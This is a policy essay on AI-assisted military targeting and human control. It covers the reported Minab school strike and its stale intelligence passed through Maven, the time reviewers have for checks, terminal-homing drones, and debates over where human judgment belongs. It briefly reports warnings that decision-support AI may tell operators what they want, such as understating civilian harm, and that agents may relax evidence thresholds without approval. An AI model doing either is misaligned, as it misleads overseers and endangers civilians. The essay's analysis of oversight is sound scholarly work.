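Accounts of the death toll differ. In the first days, Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that 150 students had died, according to Stewart and Ali, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*. Iranian state media reported at least 168 children killed. The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI* (2026) cites Iran's ambassador to the United Nations as saying that at least 175 people died, most of them young children. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reported Iranian claims of 168 to 180 deaths and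 a journalist's objection that nobody outside the regime had confirmed them. A UN fact-finding mission later reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children, and calls the strike the deadliest American targeting error of the century for children.

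The Pentagon began a full investigation in March but had not published its report by early December. The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that officials intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. Draft bills in both houses of Congress would compel the report's release. Most public information about the investigation comes from anonymous officials involved in it. Several outlets attribute nearly identical findings to a Bloomberg investigation, so their accounts probably share the same sources and do not confirm one another.

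These officials told the Los Angeles Times that the error began with old intelligence. Years earlier, analysts had identified the site as a military compound. By 2017 new walls and entrances separated the school from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

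Staff then loaded the site into Maven with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists that had taken hours in past conflicts now took minutes. The officials said some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. Cuts had reduced Centcom's team of such specialists from ten to one, and planners had decided not to involve the team.

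Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The UN mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

### Whether AI played a part

According to the officials, the wrong classification was already in the database. They do not describe an AI model that looked at a school and identified it as a barracks. Their account does support the more limited claims that the site passed through Maven and that some people checked less carefully because they trusted the software. The Pentagon has not officially confirmed either claim. No public evidence shows that Claude handled the file on the school.

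In March, Centcom declined to say whether AI had a role, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth to ask whether Maven had identified the school as a target. NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'* reports that David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that he believed a human had made the decision and AI had helped with the targeting, though he did not claim to have seen the inquiry's findings. Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran* reports that a US senator said there was "no reason to believe" that AI had been involved in targeting in the war, but wanted to know for certain. The senator's statement is hard to reconcile with Cooper's public statement in March about AI tools, and it suggests that even legislators have been told little.

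People classified the site, failed to correct the record and approved the strike. But they may have checked less because they expected software to do the checking, a task Palantir says the software's makers had never taken on. Blaming only the people or only the software would therefore miss part of what went wrong. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the feature had already caught some anomalies.

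### What a reviewer can check in a minute

Suppose ten reviewers work an eight-hour shift without a break. Together they have 288,000 seconds (10 × 8 × 3,600). If the software nominates 1,000 targets, each target gets 288 seconds, a little under five minutes. If it nominates 5,000, each gets about 58 seconds.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours, so the smaller number is realistic for a large air campaign. However, planners would have prepared many of those targets earlier, and the number of reviewers is not public.

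What a reviewer could do in that time depends on the tools available. Suppose it takes:

- 20 seconds to read the target's record
- 60 seconds to open the newest satellite image and find its date
- 60 seconds to compare it with the image behind the original classification
- 90 seconds to look up the coordinates on a public map and search for what is there
- 120 seconds to query a separate database or ask a colleague

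All five checks take 350 seconds. A reviewer with 288 seconds can complete the first four, while one with 58 seconds can read the record and glance at one image.

In Minab, comparing two images might have been enough to identify the school, because the walls and the football pitch had been visible for years. A web search could also have worked. The school had a website and dozens of photographs of its pupils online, according to a Reuters investigation republished in Aaj News' *Bombed Iranian girls school had vivid website and years-long online presence* (2026). The analyst's note from 2019 would have been harder to find. Rereading the targeting record for an hour would have revealed none of this, so extra time helps only if reviewers use it to consult sources other than the file the software used.

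Reviewers could also divide their time unevenly. With 5,000 nominations, they might spend 30 seconds on each of the 4,500 that seem straightforward, which leaves 153,000 seconds for the other 500, or just over five minutes each. But someone has to decide which 500 need the longer review. The Minab site had a settled classification and might have received only 30 seconds, unless reviewers treated the age of its evidence as a reason for concern.

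Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, says that planning for about 1,000 targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months, while one person using the company's software did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks in the war with Iran. Assuming 40-hour weeks, planning time per target fell from between 52 and 104 hours of work to 144 seconds. Palantir has a commercial interest in the comparison, which may also leave out people who built the target files or checked them later. But if it is even roughly right, the planner could not have examined most of the targets in any detail.

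Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), gave its subject as the human rights and humanitarian implications of military AI. The witnesses' point is plausible because approval takes only one tap, while a reviewer can exercise control only with a practical chance of finding a reason to refuse.

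Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants a legal minimum for the time between a machine's recommendation and an attack. Its paper *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* proposes five seconds, with exceptions for systems that intercept incoming munitions and waivers for commanders. The figure comes largely from studies of drivers who take back control from automated cars. Drivers with less than about three seconds could not build even minimal awareness of the situation, and their understanding kept improving with more time, up to about seven seconds.

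Five seconds may be enough to notice what a screen shows, which could matter in air defence, but it is far too short for any of the checks on a building except perhaps reading its label. The group also cites the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 and puts the time from detection to impact at under ten seconds. According to other accounts, the crew had about a minute to decide. If so, they had far more than the proposed minimum and still made the mistake.

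### When software interprets the evidence

An approver who doubts a conventional system's proposal can ask which rule or threshold put the target on the list. This is harder with a language-model agent, a program that relies on a model such as Claude to plan steps towards a goal, use sensors or other software, examine the results and try again. Jovana Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that such agents take over interpretation and initiative as well as sorting, and that human judgment about their work then has little effect.

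Davidovic, a philosopher, gives the example of a commander who thinks one of several trucks is carrying a hostage. The commander can tell an AI agent in plain language to find the right truck. The agent might detect that three cameras had picked up a patch of blue matching the hostage's clothes, and give a probable answer with reasons. No programmer would have had to anticipate the request, whereas an older system could search only for things people had specified or trained it to find.

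This flexibility also lets the agent decide when it has enough evidence. If tree shade made an enemy vehicle look the wrong colour on an earlier mission, the agent might accept lower confidence next time, or send another sensor, without human approval. It can break a broad order, such as keeping control of the air over a sector, into smaller tasks and reorder them when a new radar track appears. It might also rate a quiet area as a greater threat because a similar radar pattern once preceded an ambush. Two targets could then reach the approver with the same label even though the agent required much more evidence for one than for the other.

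Davidovic's argument depends on a modest test: whatever else people want human judgment in targeting to achieve, it should at least help explain why forces struck one target rather than another. Intelligence analysis and data fusion usually explain most of that choice. If an AI agent does this work, the judgment of the person who approves the strike explains little, even though the strike could not have happened without it.

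To support this, Davidovic compares the approver to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the type of gun the killer used, but doesn't mention a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor brings charges. We would explain the mistake by what the officer left out rather than by the prosecutor's decision to charge.

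Davidovic considers other places where human judgment might enter. Developers use judgment when they build and test an agent, but an agent that sets its own sub-goals and changes them as it learns may act in ways that neither the developers' nor the commander's intentions can explain. People could supervise the agent while it works, but it would process too much for anyone to follow without help from another AI. They would then be judging whether the supervising AI was working properly rather than whether a particular building is a lawful target.

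The prosecutor comparison works best if the prosecutor has no access to the rest of the evidence. A prosecutor who asks where the suspect was that night may find the video. Similarly, an approver's position depends on whether they can open the original reports and have time to read them. The approver doesn't need to watch everything the agent did, because one good check on the proposed target may expose an error wherever it arose.

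Human staffs have also always chosen what a commander or pilot sees. Ekelhof's F-16 pilot received a condensed package and no raw intelligence. Davidovic could answer that people had at least interpreted the evidence for that package and could explain their reasons. But human interpretation doesn't guarantee a good result. If the officials' account of Minab is right, much of the error came from human judgment, since people classified the site and failed to correct the record. The strike would therefore pass Davidovic's test. An agent with access to both databases might even have found the analyst's note.

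However, an agent can also introduce errors. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that such systems may produce the answers operators want, for example by understating civilian harm that would complicate the mission. An approver would struggle to detect this, because a low estimate removes the main reason to look more closely.

Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far militaries have gone in using such agents. There is no public evidence, for example, that Anduril's battle-management system, Lattice, is built around a language model. Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic and recommends better testing, along with safeguards that no language model interprets. One such safeguard might be a fixed rule that blocks any target without a recent image. Nothing in the agent's memory could lead it to relax the rule, but someone would still have to look at the image.

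### Whether faster tools leave more time for checking

Defenders of AI targeting say that software can take over tedious work and leave people more time for judgment. Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led Centcom, favours using AI in target selection because it can process huge amounts of data much faster than people, according to Task & Purpose. David Deptula, another retired general, told the same outlet that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. Summers accepts that militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, but wants them to redesign it so that the technology speeding up targeting also improves checking.

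Software can save a lot of time in preparing targets. Suppose a staff has 300 hours to prepare and check 100 targets, and spends two hours preparing each one and one hour checking it. If software cuts preparation to five minutes per target, the staff can spend almost three hours checking each one. It could also increase the list to about 277 targets and still check each for an hour. But if commanders ask for 1,000 targets, the staff has only 13 minutes to check each one, and at 2,000 it has four minutes.

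In the war with Iran, the military seems to have used the time saved mainly to strike more targets sooner. The officials who described the Minab inquiry said the demand for an overwhelming first attack had left less time to finalise targets. The military had also cut the staff who might have used any spare hours to look for civilians. This is evidence of how one force used the technology under pressure, and a different commander could have used the same software to check a shorter list more thoroughly.

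Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven's AI targeting reduced harm or improved accuracy. A rise in deaths would not by itself show that the software caused them, because the number of strikes and the rules for them also change between campaigns. But it does mean that those who promise greater precision should produce figures. Their best evidence so far is an anonymous report that Palantir's new checking feature has caught "some anomalies", with no indication of how many it missed.

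Any spare time may also disappear. According to a 2026 article in the US Army War College's War Room, more sensors, more autonomous systems and more complex networks will speed up the kill chain and make each decision harder, and human performance will deteriorate as a result. The experiments on deference also suggest that people tend to check less carefully when a system is nearly always right.

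### Weapons that finish the attack

Software can also take over after the operator's last act. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* traces this development from the Norden bombsight of the Second World War, which calculated when to release a bomb. With the laser-guided bombs of the Vietnam War, operators marked the target with a beam. With a JDAM, they only had to enter coordinates. Developers are now working on weapons that recognise targets themselves. The operator would specify a set of targets and a "kill box", the area in which the weapon may attack them.

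Small attack drones show why militaries want such features. A pilot usually steers the drone by video over a radio link, which jamming or a hill can break just before impact. With terminal homing, the pilot marks a target on the video while the link still works. Software then tracks the target and steers the drone into it, even if the pilot loses the video. Wood and colleagues call this "last mile targeting" and treat it separately from weapons that are autonomous throughout an attack, because a person may still have chosen the target.

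The pilot's judgment can go out of date before the drone arrives. If a drone flying at 25 metres per second loses its link a kilometre from the target, it will hit 40 seconds later. In that time a person can walk about 55 metres, and a car at 36 kilometres per hour can travel 400. If passers-by enter the target area at random, once every ten minutes on average, the chance that at least one enters during those 40 seconds is 1 − e^(−40/600), or about 6 per cent. If the drone flies for five minutes without a link, the chance rises to 39 per cent.

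Older weapons have this problem too. A Tomahawk flying 1,000 kilometres at about 880 kilometres an hour takes more than an hour to arrive, and a school that was empty at launch may be full by then. But a Tomahawk sent to fixed coordinates will go where its operators chose, whereas homing software can also switch targets. If an enemy truck drives behind a building and a similar truck comes out, the software may follow the wrong one. The drone would then hit a vehicle that nobody had identified, even though the pilot's identification was correct when the link broke.

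A pilot who releases such a weapon therefore has to judge what could happen before impact as well as what is on the screen. A lone vehicle on an open road is a safer choice than the same vehicle near a junction, even if the pilot is equally sure of its identity. With a kill box, the pilot may not have seen any particular target, and has to judge whether anything else in the area could resemble one while the weapon is active. In May 2026 Senator Joni Ernst said that the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace its directive on autonomy "was not designed to contemplate", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. When the two are combined, software may propose the target and then guide the weapon after a person approves it.

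The legal duty to cancel a mistaken attack offers little protection when the pilot has no link to the drone, because the pilot can't see that the scene has changed or stop the attack. Designers can make the drone break off if it loses the target, if the object no longer matches the one the pilot marked, or if a set time has passed, but someone has to choose those limits in advance. Strict limits will waste drones by making them break off attacks on real targets, while loose limits will let a drone continue when a person watching the video would have turned it away.

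## Should human judgment be required at the trigger pull or earlier?

People use their judgment to set the limits that make a drone break off an attack, but they do this before the drone takes off. Some think this can be enough, while others want a person to consider each target at the moment of firing. The dispute centres on "meaningful human control", the contested standard that human involvement in an attack must be more than a formality. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013, when he called on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons, as the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) recounts.

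### Control over each attack

Moyes wanted people to control individual attacks. Article 36 objects to a person pressing a button on a computer's cue without enough understanding, so a shot can fail its standard even though a human fired. An officer who approves a target after looking at a file for 20 seconds would probably fail it too.

Human Rights Watch argued in 2016 that people should control individual attacks, not just overall operations, and that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons could guarantee this. One reason to judge each attack separately is that a commander who gives general approval may not know the details of each target. The commander may be right that the enemy trucks in a valley are lawful targets but not know that one of them has picked up refugees. Someone who has to look at that truck before firing has a chance to find out, and if they do, the law requires them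 to call off the attack.

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. "Tracking" requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant to the situation. "Tracing" requires its behaviour to lead back to at least one person with a proper moral understanding of it. They think autonomous weapons will fail the tracking condition, because these weapons cannot follow the reasoning that the law requires or adjust to everything morally relevant around them. For example, a missile homing on a tank will carry on even if the crew climbs out with raised hands, which would give a soldier a reason to stop.

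Wood replies with the example of an office thermostat. Its owner sets it to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, forgetting that the people coming to a meeting include a colleague who must not get cold because of a medical condition. The thermostat does not respond to this moral reason for a warmer room, but the owner still controls it and has just used it thoughtlessly. Wood adds that no rule of international law requires a weapon to respond to reasons.

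The example distinguishes controlling a device from using it well, but it is less convincing about timing. Wood holds that the thermostat would remain under control even if its owner could adjust it only early in the morning. One could equally say that the owner had control then but had lost it by the time the colleague arrived. Which description is right matters little for an office heater, but it matters more for a weapon, because people may die after the operator's last chance to adjust it.

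Wood's objection to the phrase "individual attacks" is stronger. Taken literally, the phrase would forbid the automatic systems that ships and tanks have long used to destroy incoming missiles. It could also forbid a shell that scatters several warheads, since nobody can foresee what each one will encounter. In law, an "attack" can also be a larger operation made up of many strikes. Campaigners could exempt defensive systems and define an attack more broadly, but they would then have to say how broad an attack can be before nobody is really considering its targets. Not all of the idea's advocates want a person to control every shot directly. Roff, who developed the concept with Moyes in 2016, wrote in 2024 that it had never been an argument for direct physical control and that it concerned the processes and rules by which people govern weapons.

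### Control spread across the targeting process

Ekelhof describes targeting as a system of "distributed control" and thinks it is a mistake to look for control only between one operator and one weapon. In the F-16 mission, people other than the pilot had settled nearly everything before take-off, some of them before anyone had considered which weapon to use. Ekelhof warns that a treaty based on a mistaken picture of current targeting could weaken existing law. For example, a force might comply with a rule about pressing the button but neglect the vetting that makes pressing it reasonable.

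In a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about American policy. Deveraux wants the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgment throughout an engagement instead of fixating on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon.

This approach directs attention to where many errors begin, as with the wrong coordinates for Belgrade. But distributed control can fail if people rely on checks that nobody made. Suppose five people review a target, and each independently catches half of all errors. About 3 errors in 100 will get past all five (0.5⁵). If the last four assume that the first has checked the target properly, 50 in 100 will get through, even though the process chart looks the same. Something like this may have happened before the school strike in Minab, if staff did rely on the Maven software to flag outdated intelligence.

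Ekelhof's account also describes where people exercise control, but not how much control is enough. Ekelhof accepts that meaningful human control could still serve as that threshold, provided it is applied to the organisation. Someone would then have to specify which checks a force may not skip and who has to know that they took place.

### Certifying the target and the weapon

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed such checks in a 2019 article in Technology and Society. She wants "meaningful human certification" at two points. A senior decision-maker would certify both that a target is legitimate and the conditions under which it remains so. Engineers and the military would separately certify that the weapon can identify and engage that kind of target better than a person could in similar circumstances.

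Cummings doubts that the moment of release is a good time to exercise judgment. A pilot has to reach the right point in the sky while watching for enemy missiles, and this workload makes errors more likely. Some weapons send back video until impact, which gives the operator a brief chance to divert them from a wrong target, but under the same pressure. Even a perfectly attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react. Cummings concludes that people exercise the most meaningful control when they decide beforehand which targets to attack and under what conditions.

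She thinks a Tomahawk missile already outperforms a pilot against a fixed target such as a well-mapped building. She wanted people to keep identifying targets that appear suddenly or move, because the image-recognition systems of 2019 failed on familiar objects in unfamiliar positions, such as a bus lying on its side. If machines ever proved better at this too, she argued, militaries would be obliged to use them. She also wants to end American weapons manufacturers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

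The Minab strike exposes a weakness in this certification scheme. Nothing public suggests that the missiles missed their intended target, so the failure lay in approving it. Cummings allows for such errors and says the line of accountability for them is clear. But a certificate can also go out of date without anyone making a new decision, as the site's classification did when part of the compound became a school. Certification would have caught the change only if the approval had expired or someone had been required to renew it against a recent image.

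Certifying the weapon raises a different problem, because whether it is "better than a person" depends on which person it is compared with. A classifier might outperform a fighter pilot who glimpses a helicopter at speed, but not a team of analysts with a week to study a photograph. Cummings acknowledged in 2019 that engineers did not know how to predict when an image classifier would fail. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, but in the 2026 tests on unfamiliar aircraft variants, the stronger model was more likely to classify them as known types with high confidence.

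### Weapons as an extension of the user's will

Wood argues that a person can control a weapon even if nobody can recall or redirect it after launch. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. In Wood's view, control requires people in the policy loop.

He illustrates this with an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car, but not a tank from a bulldozer. The person deploying it can respond to this limitation in several ways:

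- Keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it only at night, when bulldozers and tractors are unlikely to be out.
- Limit its range, and make it switch itself off after an hour.
- Require all its sensors to agree before it attacks, or add a camera where military and civilian vehicles mix.
- Turn off the vibration sensor on soft ground, where even a tank may produce no signal.
- Load a list of markings that it must never attack.

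Each measure limits what the weapon might do. Wood calls a weapon "will-extending" if its strikes follow from what a soldier decided, such as to destroy every armoured vehicle in one grid square. The soldier must understand the weapon well enough to foresee its likely effects. Wood also rules out weapons that keep learning in the field.

By contrast, a "will-offloading" system leads people to give up their own judgment. Wood's main example is the AI decision-support system. A person who defers to its recommendations has very little control, even if they approve every strike. Wood's view therefore reverses the usual ranking, because a soldier who plans carefully and launches an autonomous weapon may exercise more control than an officer who approves a hundred strikes by deferring to the system. Wood accepts that good design and training can keep people who use decision-support systems from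 giving up their judgment.

Advance limits, such as allowing a weapon to operate only at night, can greatly reduce risk, but only if their assumptions hold. Suppose a bulldozer or tractor enters the area on average once every 10 hours by day and once every 100 hours by night. A weapon active for one hour has about a 9.5 per cent chance of meeting one by day and a 1 per cent chance by night (1 − e^(−0.1) and 1 − e^(−0.01)). If fighting has driven families to flee on tractors after dark, one might pass every five hours, and the chance at night rises to 18 per cent. A person watching a video feed might notice the families, but the weapon would keep operating under a limit that no longer reduced the risk.

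An example in Just Security raises a similar problem with targets that scatter. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to find cover. A person selected the formation, but the drones would have to determine which tanks had belonged to it. It is unclear whether the Pentagon's definition of a "specific target group" still covers the scattered tanks.

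Wood would probably say that the brigade should have foreseen this and set a limit for it. He also holds that a soldier who mistakenly strikes a bulldozer may still have had control of the weapon, just as a grenade thrown at enemies in a building remains under the thrower's control even if it kills a civilian nobody knew was there. This is consistent, but control in this sense doesn't rule out reckless or unlawful use of the weapon, as Wood agrees. Campaigners who want the standard to protect civilians are therefore asking for more than control as Wood defines it.

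### What only the person at the trigger can notice

One way to test these positions is to ask what the person at the trigger can notice that nobody could have settled earlier. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) gives an example from August 2009, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Twenty hours into a firefight, intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing enemy movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they engaged the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded, one by a gunshot and one by a ricochet. The title implies that the platoon had fired on its own side.

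Ramos concludes that machines should inform such decisions but never make them. He argues that soldiers in close combat have to infer what people intend. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and a figure at a window may be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot. He thinks software can calculate probabilities from such scenes but cannot exercise judgment about them.

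Ramos's own case gives this conclusion little support. Experienced people looked through good scopes and were wrong. The three reports may not have been independent, because men who have heard the enemy is approaching tend to see movement as hostile. Ramos says AI that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. If the movement came from other Rangers, an accurate live map of friendly positions could have settled the question before anyone looked. Planners could not have drawn that map before the mission, though, because nobody knew where each unit would be after 20 hours of fighting. Some facts can be settled only late, but the person firing is not necessarily best placed to settle them.

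Ramos advocates human judgment at the trigger, but he would allow autonomous weapons a larger role at high altitude and over open ocean, where he expects less clutter. This is also the setting in which pilots fire beyond visual range. His exception may be too broad, since the crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg misidentified aircraft over open water, partly because friendly, civilian and hostile aircraft were in the same airspace.

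The management scholar Michael Santoro takes the opposite view in an essay for the Modern War Institute. In his example, soldiers see a white van after intelligence has linked one to a threat, and they have to judge whether it is dangerous from its movements, the timing and its distance from known threats. Santoro argues that if such cues are systematic enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they are not, the person is relying on intuition under stress. To the objection that every battle is new, he replies that a situation too strange for a well-trained model will probably be too strange for a frightened soldier as well.

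Santoro argues that the important decision is how to balance missed threats against wrongful attacks, and that commanders and designers should make it in advance. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong instead of second-guessing each target. He does not account for the wrongful strikes that could happen before operators stop a failing system. Suppose a system's error rate rises from 1 to 10 per cent, and operators stop it after two wrong strikes in any 20. They have only about a 61 per cent chance of stopping it within the first 20 strikes after the change. They also have to know which strikes were wrong, which assessors often can't tell from the air. Operators could react sooner to other signs, such as a sudden rise in the number of proposed targets.

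Santoro's case is strongest when the operator has "no more information than the system itself possesses". Operators differ greatly in how much they know beyond what the system has.

| Person firing | What others could settle earlier | What may change by the moment of firing | Whether the operator can notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot bombing a compound through cloud | Whether the site is military | People arriving at the site | Only if somebody radios |
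| Drone crew watching video | Which vehicle to attack | A passer-by, or a surrender | Usually, while the link works |
| Air-defence officer with a track | Airline routes and rules for firing | The aircraft's height, course and replies | Yes, if the display is clear and there is time |
| Officer approving an AI-generated target | Whether an old classification is still correct | A new use of the building | Only with a recent image or another source |
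| Infantry leader in close combat | Rules of engagement | Who is moving, and what they seem to be doing | Often, but with frequent errors |

Requiring human judgment at the trigger pull would therefore help a drone crew much more than the pilot above the clouds. The pilot would need new evidence or someone on the ground who could report a change.

### Whether a less accurate person can still help

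Eric Wesley, a retired US Army general, and Aaron Poynton, who runs a defence technology company, argue in Small Wars Journal that the most humane judgment may come well before the weapon fires. They imagine a commander who authorises an autonomous system for one hour, in a defined area, against enemy armoured vehicles, with confidence thresholds and abort procedures. They doubt that an exhausted person clicking "approve" in the final second would add anything.

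They support this with a comparison from General John Murray, who once led Army Futures Command. A young soldier who correctly sorted 80 per cent of vehicle flash cards into friend and foe could qualify as a tank gunner, while experimental algorithms reached about 98.8 per cent on recognition tasks. But a flash-card test does not reproduce battlefield conditions, and a human check may still catch some of the more accurate algorithm's errors.

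Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass through an area and 10 are enemy tanks. An algorithm that correctly classifies 98.8 per cent of the tanks and 98.8 per cent of the other vehicles will flag, on average, 9.9 tanks and 11.9 other vehicles, so fewer than half of its targets are tanks. A gunner working alone with 80 per cent accuracy on both groups would flag 8 tanks and 198 other vehicles. If the gunner instead checks the algorithm's targets, and his errors are independent of the algorithm's, 7.9 tanks and 2.4 other vehicles remain. About 77 per cent of the targets are then tanks, although two more tanks escape. This benefit disappears if the gunner sees only the algorithm's label or defers to it. The case for keeping a person at the trigger therefore depends more on whether that person has separate evidence and time to use it than on whether the person or the algorithm is more accurate.

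Legal scholars also debate qualities other than accuracy. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany (2025) opposes autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules of war better than people do, because people can choose to do more than the rules demand, such as sparing an enemy they may lawfully kill. Heller (2023) objects that arguments of this kind rest on an idealised human soldier who perceives accurately and reasons well. Both points have force, since soldiers are capable of mercy and also of cruelty and panic. Mercy at the trigger also needs a prompt, such as the face a sniper can see, which a pilot firing at a symbol lacks.

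### What American policy requires

DoD Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve each engagement. A former official whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023 says in War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that his colleagues deliberately left out the phrase "human in the loop." He would stop talking about loops altogether, because the term suggests continuous oversight that even conventional weapons lack.

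The former official's examples show how early human judgment may come. When more missiles approach a ship than a person can handle, an operator can switch the Phalanx gun to automatic, and the decision to switch counts as human judgment. A future air-to-air missile might use AI to find its own target after launch, and no one could recall it. A commander would still have authorised force and a pilot would still have fired the missile, much as with today's radar-guided missiles. He regards an uncrewed aircraft sent to find and attack enemy bombers as a harder case.

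The directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon, but it requires senior officials to conduct two additional reviews of some of them, one before formal development and one before use in the field. Defensive systems that protect ships and bases are exempt. The directive also requires autonomous weapons to be understandable to trained operators, give clear feedback on their status, and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

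"Appropriate" has no formal definition, so practice can change without new hardware. Anduril's Altius drones can recognise and track targets by themselves, and the company describes one person supervising a team of them. In 2023, however, its chief executive said that an operator must still make the final decision to engage. According to Just Security, such a weapon can be semi-autonomous because a military has chosen to operate it that way. A commander could in principle remove the requirement for a human to pull the trigger by changing the procedure.

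### The revised doctrine and the bills in Congress

The directive governs weapons, while the Pentagon's joint targeting doctrine sets out how forces choose what to attack. According to the Bloomberg report that NDTV republished, the doctrine's April 2026 revision has a new chapter on the future, which says the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The chapter describes a future monitoring role for people, similar to the role Santoro gives to operators.

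Other passages in the doctrine are more cautious, warning against relying on AI output without human oversight. An appendix on past problems states that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for following the law whatever tools they use. The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply them.

A Joint Staff spokesperson told Bloomberg that the changes came from a multi-year process that drew on exercises and wargames, and pointed to new material on reducing civilian harm. A Pentagon official added that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This statement and the official's assurance about a human in the loop for critical decisions both describe present practice, whereas the disputed chapter concerns the future. The assurance also goes beyond what the directive requires,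 but it doesn't define which decisions are critical. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had insisted, among other limits, that humans should make the final decision to use force.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) allowed 90 days, until 3 September, for updating the directive, but no report of a new version had appeared by early December. The memorandum also orders annual reviews. A week after it was issued, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would manage the risks if a rapid rewrite shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

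Because the Pentagon can rewrite its directive in 90 days, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) urges Congress to set a minimum level of human involvement in law. On 17 July, three House members from both parties introduced the Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act, H.R. 9729. According to Wesley and Poynton in Small Wars Journal, the bill would require the Pentagon to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending any use of force that involves AI. Intentionally lethal uses would need "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", and the "or" leaves open when a person must make the judgment. The bill exempts systems that intercept incoming weapons.

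For five years after enactment, the bill would also require forces to verify targets against a second source that AI alone had not produced. This may matter more than the wording about the loop, because it would give a reviewer evidence for disagreeing. In Minab, a dated satellite photograph could have been the second source. An air-defence crew with a minute to act would have fewer options. Two sources that repeated the same old database entry would also meet the requirement without adding a real check.

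The Pentagon is building an organisation to use these weapons. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that Hegseth ordered work towards an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, and that a Senate defence bill would authorise something similar. A Pentagon memo of 3 December set milestones for the command, but Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes support in Congress as doubtful.

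### The United Nations text

Diplomats in Geneva have largely replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood suggests that some states had come to see the older phrase as too political. The new phrase also allows for judgment at different times. A 2025 draft made it more specific by requiring that a weapon's effects be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for its use.

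Much of that content was gone by the time the expert group finished its work in early September 2026. Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*, a Greek-language account of Washington Post reporting, says that the United States and Russia pressed for the changes. According to Human Rights Watch, which followed the talks, the final text dropped predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, along with references to the design and development of weapons. It also narrowed the scope from international law in general to the law of armed conflict. The text still recognises that complying with that law requires human judgment and control.

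These deletions should trouble people who would place judgment early as much as those who want it at the trigger. In Wood's account, a soldier can set sensible limits only for a weapon with predictable effects, and Cummings wants testers to show that a weapon is reliable before anyone uses it. If a treaty does not require human judgment at the moment of firing, the requirements on weapon design matter more.

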